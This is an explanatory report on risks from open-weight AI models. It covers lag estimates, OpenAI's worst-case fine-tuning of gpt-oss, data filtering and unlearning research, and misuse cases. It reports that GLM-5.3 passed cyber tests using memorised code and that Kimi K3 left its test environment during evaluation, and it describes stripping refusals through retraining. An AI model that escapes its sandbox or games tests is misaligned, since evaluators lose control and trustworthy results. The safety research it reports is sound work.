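| Estimate by | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
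|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Best available | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, ranges | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
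| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ most for V4-Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. This difference could arise without any misreported scores, because DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it published, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results.

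How V4-Pro compares with Opus 4.6 depends heavily on whether the test questions are public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4-Pro was slightly ahead on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which outsiders have mostly not seen, V4-Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

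Training for the public tests may partly explain why the gap is smaller there than on PortBench. Questions and answers circulate online and get into the training data, sometimes by accident, and a developer can also drill a model on similar problems. Either raises the model's score more than its ability to solve new problems. Other factors probably contribute too. Both models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference to show, and closed models may be better at the long stretches of independent work that PortBench requires.

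GLM-5.2 also did worse in CAISI's testing than its developer's claim suggested. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% when CAISI tested it on PortBench, no better than V4-Pro and well below the older Opus 4.6.

Memorisation can distort cyber tests too. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well, so such tests may overstate the ability of both open and closed models without necessarily making the lag look shorter.

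In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. By yaroslavvb's calculation, that put it level with GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier. Later in the year Artificial Analysis changed to an index with more secret questions, and open models scored much lower on it. This lengthens the measured lag only if open models' scores fell further than closed models' scores, as one would expect if open models owed more of their old scores to familiar questions.

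The measured lag depends on the choice of tasks, even when models haven't been trained for the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the general index. Scores also depend on the test setup. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A careless host could lower a model's scores in the same way.

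For general ability, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months deserves more trust than the three or four months from public tests, because people mostly want models for new problems. The cyber estimates are harder to rank because they come from different models and different kinds of task. A range of four to seven months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

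ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

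On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Defenders of a real network might detect the failed attempts, though, which the range does not penalise.

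UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error, and they did not express it as a lag in months. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. During testing, the model left its test environment, an incident that does not appear in the joint assessment.

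### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally good model. If the lag of four to seven months held for the jump in April 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the question, thinks this has already happened. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag is less alarming, because it puts GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

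Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders benefit from this head start, but finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

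Defenders also differ in how fast they can move. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Four months may be plenty for a browser maker but far too short for a hospital with old equipment. Some defenders get less than four months, because only those with access to the closed model get the head start. A foreign defender who relied on Mythos 5 lost 18 days of that head start because of the American order in June.

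A constant lag delays public access to an ability but does not prevent it. If the lag stays at six months, downloadable models will be able to do in six months whatever closed models can do today. This may satisfy a government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead, but it is much less reassuring to one that worries about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the delay is too short for society to prepare, lengthening it from four months to seven may not help much.

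The lag depends on some developers continuing to publish the weights of models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones, and they could stop. It might also lengthen if closed developers prevented rivals from training on their models' outputs, although how much open models owe to that practice is disputed. Developers can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model, which could make the lag for that ability much longer than the general lag.

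## gpt-oss: testing a model as an attacker might alter it

Most measurements of the capability lag cover models as their developers supply them, but an attacker can retrain an open-weight model before using it. *Worst-case testing* means altering a model as a capable attacker might and then evaluating the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025.

### The release

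OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, links the policy change to Chinese competition. After DeepSeek's success in January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open models. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) adds a political reason: governments and companies that adopt American models also adopt American standards, and the White House had just endorsed open-weight models.

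OpenAI published a usage policy alongside the Apache 2.0 licence. It kept the training data and its most valuable methods secret.

OpenAI therefore had commercial and political reasons to want its safety tests to come out well. Goldman reports that OpenAI declined at launch to compare the models' general performance with that of Chinese open models. It did compare them on biological risk, where finding its models no more capable than the Chinese ones would support the release.

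### The imagined attacker

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's model card puts the unaltered gpt-oss-120b below High in all three fields. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues examined whether an attacker could raise it to High in biology or cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was too far from High for a little more training to matter.

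The attacker OpenAI imagined has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch, mainly for lack of expertise. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that comes to $6.3 million, which the richest such attackers could afford. They probably could not pay for the years of failed experiments from which OpenAI learned how to train the model.

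OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers, using the company's best internal methods. They produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues compared these with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The comparison with the open models estimates what the release would add to what people could already download. The comparison with o3 helps judge whether the models reach High, since a model weaker than o3 is presumably below High too. In biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what someone might extract from a closed model by tricking it.

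OpenAI's researchers did not alter the Chinese models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

### Results in biology

The table compares the altered model with human experts on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
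| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% and 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The expert scores are calculated differently across the tests. The 42% on ProtocolQA is the median expert's score, while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of expert scores. For tacit knowledge, the 80th percentile is 63%, and taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives 80%.

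The published model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. The altered version's high score therefore mainly reflects knowledge the published model already had.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues altered and tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which reports on the final release, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. The altered model was clearly ahead of the Chinese models only on TroubleshootingBench. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

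### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI tested the models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, with 12 attempts at each, the altered model scored three points below o3. Its gain over the unaltered model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four of which it classed as easy. No model completed any of them unaided, and the paper and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether hints helped.

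The alteration achieved little partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking. For instance, it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too early.

An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in *k* attempts as

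1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α reduces the value of repeated attempts, because a model that misunderstands a challenge once will often misunderstand it again. Attempts are independent when α is 1. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If α were 0.5, those 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. Someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker who tried it on a live network would probably be noticed.

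The results reassured OpenAI about gpt-oss, but they don't apply to later open models. Kimi K3, for instance, has since completed a cyber range unaided.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models without significantly advancing them. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

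### What outside reviewers changed

Before finishing the tests, OpenAI showed an early draft of the paper to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. It reran ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated models' performance, and it gave the altered model more training on errors in laboratory procedures. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not online, so that a model could not score well by remembering them.

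These changes focused on correcting laboratory procedures because much of the case for rating o3, and therefore gpt-oss, below High rested on that skill. METR (2025) explains that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct laboratory procedures.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. More importantly, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement holistically. OpenAI later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. The published scores show that the altered gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.

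METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR wrote its account under a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI approve it. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to the unpublished draft, but METR says the removal did not alter its conclusions. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as a poster for 2026. But other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same altered models, because OpenAI has not released those models.

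### What the test could not cover

The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but the tools around them will improve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software to let the model browse the web and run programs. They cite earlier work in which more elaborate setups, with several copies of a model dividing up a task, performed better. An attacker in 2027 could run weights downloaded in 2025 with whatever tools exist by then. An attacker might also restore the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of the training data.

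The test also caps the attacker's resources. METR notes that this excludes organisations with more money, even those that mean no harm. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the new weights, which a malicious person could then download.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, objects that pre-release tests often leave the attacker undefined. Zhang wants developers to state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Wallace and colleagues meet this standard better than most because they specify the attacker's skills and budget. But Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous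 but not that it is safe. A worst-case test may find nothing alarming only because the testers were not inventive enough.

The main government assessments of 2026 open-weight models did not include worst-case testing. These were CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

### Marginal risk, step by step

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models people could already download, it was estimating marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide this kind of analysis into six steps. One of their examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software:

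1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers have used automated tools to find flaws for many years.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies search their own software with the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used one for this purpose.
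5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can use language models to find flaws too.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They followed the same steps for sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion. People had long been able to make such images with editing software, but fine-tuning an open image model to depict a particular person made this much easier for non-experts. There were already victims, and no good way to stop people from using models they had downloaded.

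They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without a check of whether a search engine does the same. These gaps help explain why people reading the same research disagreed so much, though they don't make the studies wrong.

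Their finding on software flaws depended on two assumptions, listed under the sixth step, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Both look weaker in 2026, now that GLM-5.3 has turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. The finding was reasonable in 2024, but anyone relying on it today needs to redo the analysis.

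OpenAI's test covers the first and fourth steps thoroughly but has little on defences. Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot account for unforeseen kinds of harm.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about small steps adding up. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer could honestly report that its model makes little difference, but the chance would be about 2.1% after eight releases (1% × 1.1^8) and nearly 10% after 24.

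The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still testing it. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Two other companies then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI added to the comparison and found competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Although the ability of gpt-oss had not changed, this result supported OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

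A defender of the marginal-risk approach can reply that OpenAI was right to take this into account. Once people can download Kimi K2, withholding an equally capable model protects hardly anyone and deprives others of its benefits. This is a good argument for any one developer, but all of them can use it, including two companies that release similar models in the same week and each point to the other. Nobody is then responsible for the accumulated risk unless governments or the developers jointly take it on.

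The example also assumes that defences don't improve. If software makers and health agencies strengthen theirs between releases, the risk will grow more slowly and might even fall. But a developer that relies on this argument needs evidence that defences are improving fast enough.

The most direct solution is an absolute threshold, which limits the total danger regardless of what else is available. With a limit of 2% a year, the eighth release in the example would be unacceptable, although it raises the risk by the same proportion as the first. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could take open models to the High threshold. OpenAI considered both kinds of risk, since it also tested whether the altered gpt-oss reached that threshold.

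A threshold restrains only the developers who adopt it, and once a rival releases a model above it, the others can argue that staying below it no longer protects anyone. A threshold is also hard to trust if its criteria are secret. But marginal risk alone gives no stopping point, so a developer that wants one has to set an absolute limit, preferably in public and before it has a model it wants to release.

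### From test scores to a laboratory

OpenAI's definition of High depends on whether a model helps novices do something in the real world, but its tests consist of questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

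Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If one of the five successes without models had instead occurred in the group with them, the models would have appeared to raise the rate by 23%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

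Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they tended to succeed about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

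The trial is directly relevant to gpt-oss because participants could use o3, which roughly matched the altered gpt-oss on biology questions. They could also use other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Models that rivalled experts on some written tests still did not make most novices competent. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners were unlikely to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

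This result makes it less likely that gpt-oss could turn a complete beginner into a serious threat. It is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. It also does not cover a model altered for biology, or any model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But participants in the trial did not face some of the difficulties a real attacker would, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

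By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models used in a trial that large would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared.

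## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The tests of gpt-oss showed that refusals hide a model's knowledge without removing it, and that anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A lasting safeguard therefore has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or make that knowledge hard to add through further training.

The most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous material is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch on the same collection of text, with and without documents on certain biological subjects. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford.

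### How the filter chose documents

Deep Ignorance used WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetics of viruses. Its makers also compiled 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. The filter was meant to find documents that resembled those papers.

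The filtering worked in two stages, starting with keywords. A language model went through 15,231 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. They included "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". About 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main training set contained two or more of the terms.

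In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each document flagged by the keywords was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. They rewrote some of the scientific papers among them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same content outside journals.

Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens, mostly web pages, and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document from both phases. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so it removed 5.0% of that phase's documents instead of 9.4%. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, because the researchers replaced or repeated text to make up the difference.

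The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. In their test set, the keywords flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the flagged documents were relevant. That share is probably much lower on the open web, where relevant documents are rarer. Adding the classifier, with a more lenient threshold, reduced the amount removed from the main training set to 0.94%, about a ninth of what the keywords removed alone.

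Filtering was cheap. Even the most expensive version added only 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. Training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula used above, roughly 1/300 of GLM-5's total. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. They say their models can't compete with others of the same size.

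WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly after seeing only the options, so Deep Ignorance drops those questions and keeps 868. It also introduces a harder version of 1,076 questions that doesn't show the model the options. The model's choice is the possible answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

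| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | n/a |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the wording, and some from ordinary biology that the filter let through.

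General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter had almost no effect. These averages are reassuring for most users, but they are little help in judging what a vaccine researcher would lose.

### How much retraining the effect withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the finished models. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

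Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, as someone with no bad intentions might do, did not raise their score on the biology questions. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. They used about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. A run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

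Deep Ignorance is more hopeful that attackers would struggle to find good material to train on. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker would therefore be worse off than the researchers, who already had a nearly ideal collection. But nobody has measured how good such a collection needs to be, and a group that built one could share it.

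Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tests the released models and argues that the missing information may explain little or none of their resistance. If that is right, developers can't infer that a model is resistant because its training data was filtered, and would have to attack each model to find out.

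### When someone supplies the missing text

Filtering has a clearer weakness, which O'Brien and colleagues found themselves. A filtered model can still use the facts it lacks if they are supplied in the prompt. The researchers made a test of 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A model could take it "closed-book", from memory, or "open-book", with the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

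Circuit breaking did better here because it made models bad at using such text even when it was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

The researchers point out that if a search tool can find a passage, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a frontier model that can find dozens of papers, compare them and explain them to someone who would not have known what to look for. On the other hand, Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online. The same may be true of models, in which case a model without the dangerous knowledge would also be a worse research assistant. They know of no direct test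 of this in large models.

For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. The developer could offer everyone a filtered model and give only vetted scientists a version connected to a library of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model can't control which library a user connects.

### Teaching a model to forget

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge a model already has, and *tamper-resistant training* is meant to make the removal hard to reverse, for instance by simulating attacks during training. Both have a big practical advantage over filtering, because a developer can apply them to a finished model instead of training a new one.

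Unfortunately, defences such as unlearning don't last. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Casper and colleagues find that researchers who propose defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more, but even the best methods fail within several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

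Some of the published tests are also very small. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a new defence for a model with 7 billion weights. After the model was retrained on 60 examples, the effectiveness score of an established unlearning method had fallen to 0.37, compared with 0.64 when the new defence was added. That is a real improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with about 400 times as many documents.

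O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training at the end rarely changes how a model stores what it knows. They also tried teaching their filtered models false biology using corrupted versions of the papers. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the models still learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to guess better.

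Newer work tries to suppress knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top ones, which held 20% of the tokens. Then, once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

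| Weights in model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the retraining needed 20-fold, and its advantage grew with each increase in model size. Unlearning added little at any size. The side effects were modest, although the models got somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

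The table shows that 0.1 million tokens undid filtering alone, far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can probably make much of that progress by learning how such papers are written, before it has learned many facts. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also used much smaller models and chose the most efficient attack for each one. Their ratios between methods are therefore more informative than their token counts. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a hundredth of 1% of what their largest model trained on.

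*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the weights during training and then deletes that part. The experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Like filtering, this method has to start at the beginning of training.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model is unlikely to work out by itself which mutation changed a particular virus. Filtering works much less well on general tendencies that don't depend on any particular fact, such as producing offensive text. In some experiments, models that had never seen toxic text were easier to provoke into producing it than models that had, possibly because a model has to recognise such text to avoid it.

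According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to produce lasting ignorance when it removes entire fields of science or engineering, but not when it removes narrower scientific topics. A plausible reason is that a model can infer what is missing about a narrow topic from the related material left in its training data.

Filtering is a bad fit for computer security on both counts. Attackers and defenders both need to read code, spot mistakes in it and work out what a program does with unexpected input. When GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published fixes into attacks on Firefox, it first had to determine what each fix changed, as any programmer reviewing the fix would. A filter broad enough to remove this skill would have to remove much of the training text about programming. Bengio and colleagues add that strong coding ability is among the most commercially valuable things a model offers, so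 developers are reluctant to limit it.

Two further differences probably make filtering less effective for hacking than for biology. Developers now teach models to program partly by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results, and filtering documents doesn't remove skills learned through practice. Also, someone looking for flaws in a program normally shows the model the program, so the open-book problem, an exception in biology, is common in hacking.

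A developer could still remove collections of ready-made attacks from the training data, which might slow down a novice. Some Chinese developers have tried to reduce the cyber abilities of their open models. But Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability so closely tied to a beneficial one.

Biology has a milder version of the same conflict, because people who develop vaccines need to know about viruses. More precise filters would help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes individual words and passages instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless text. A filter could then remove a few paragraphs from a textbook and keep the rest.

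### From small models to the frontier

No published experiment has shown that any of these methods produces durable ignorance in a frontier-scale model. The largest models in the filtering experiments described here are O'Brien and colleagues', with 6.9 billion weights, while Rathi and Radford's had at most 1.8 billion. GLM-5.2 has over 700 times as many weights as the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, so the encouraging trend they found would have to hold far beyond the sizes they tested.

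Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues list public statements from 2025 by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the companies explained precisely in these statements what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result, so outsiders can't tell from the statements whether the filtering kept any knowledge out of a model.

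OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published relevant test results, and the results are discouraging. Casper and colleagues interpret the worst-case tests of gpt-oss as evidence that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective. The filter may have been too narrow, or a larger model may need less material to learn the same thing. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without details of the filter.

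Some specialised open models rely more heavily on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as the preferred safeguard for models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Later research found that further training could improve some of the abilities Evo 2's makers hoped to limit.

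Scaling up a text filter raises problems that don't arise in a small experiment. GLM-5 trained on about 50 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' models, whose main training set was in English. A filter for a multilingual model has to recognise the same knowledge in every language the model trains on, and in images if the model accepts them. If a collection contained a million relevant documents, even a filter that caught 98% of them would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the researchers used for their attack. The developer might discover the missed documents only at the end of training, and would then have to start again.

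Filtering also can't help with models that have already been released. It protects the public only if most developers of capable open models do it, and only as the existing unfiltered models become outdated.

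## Recorded misuse and defensive use of downloadable models

Filtering training data does not change models that people have already downloaded, and by 2026 there was some evidence of how people were using them. In October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in at least 14 countries. Three months earlier, Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in on its own servers after closed American models refused to help.

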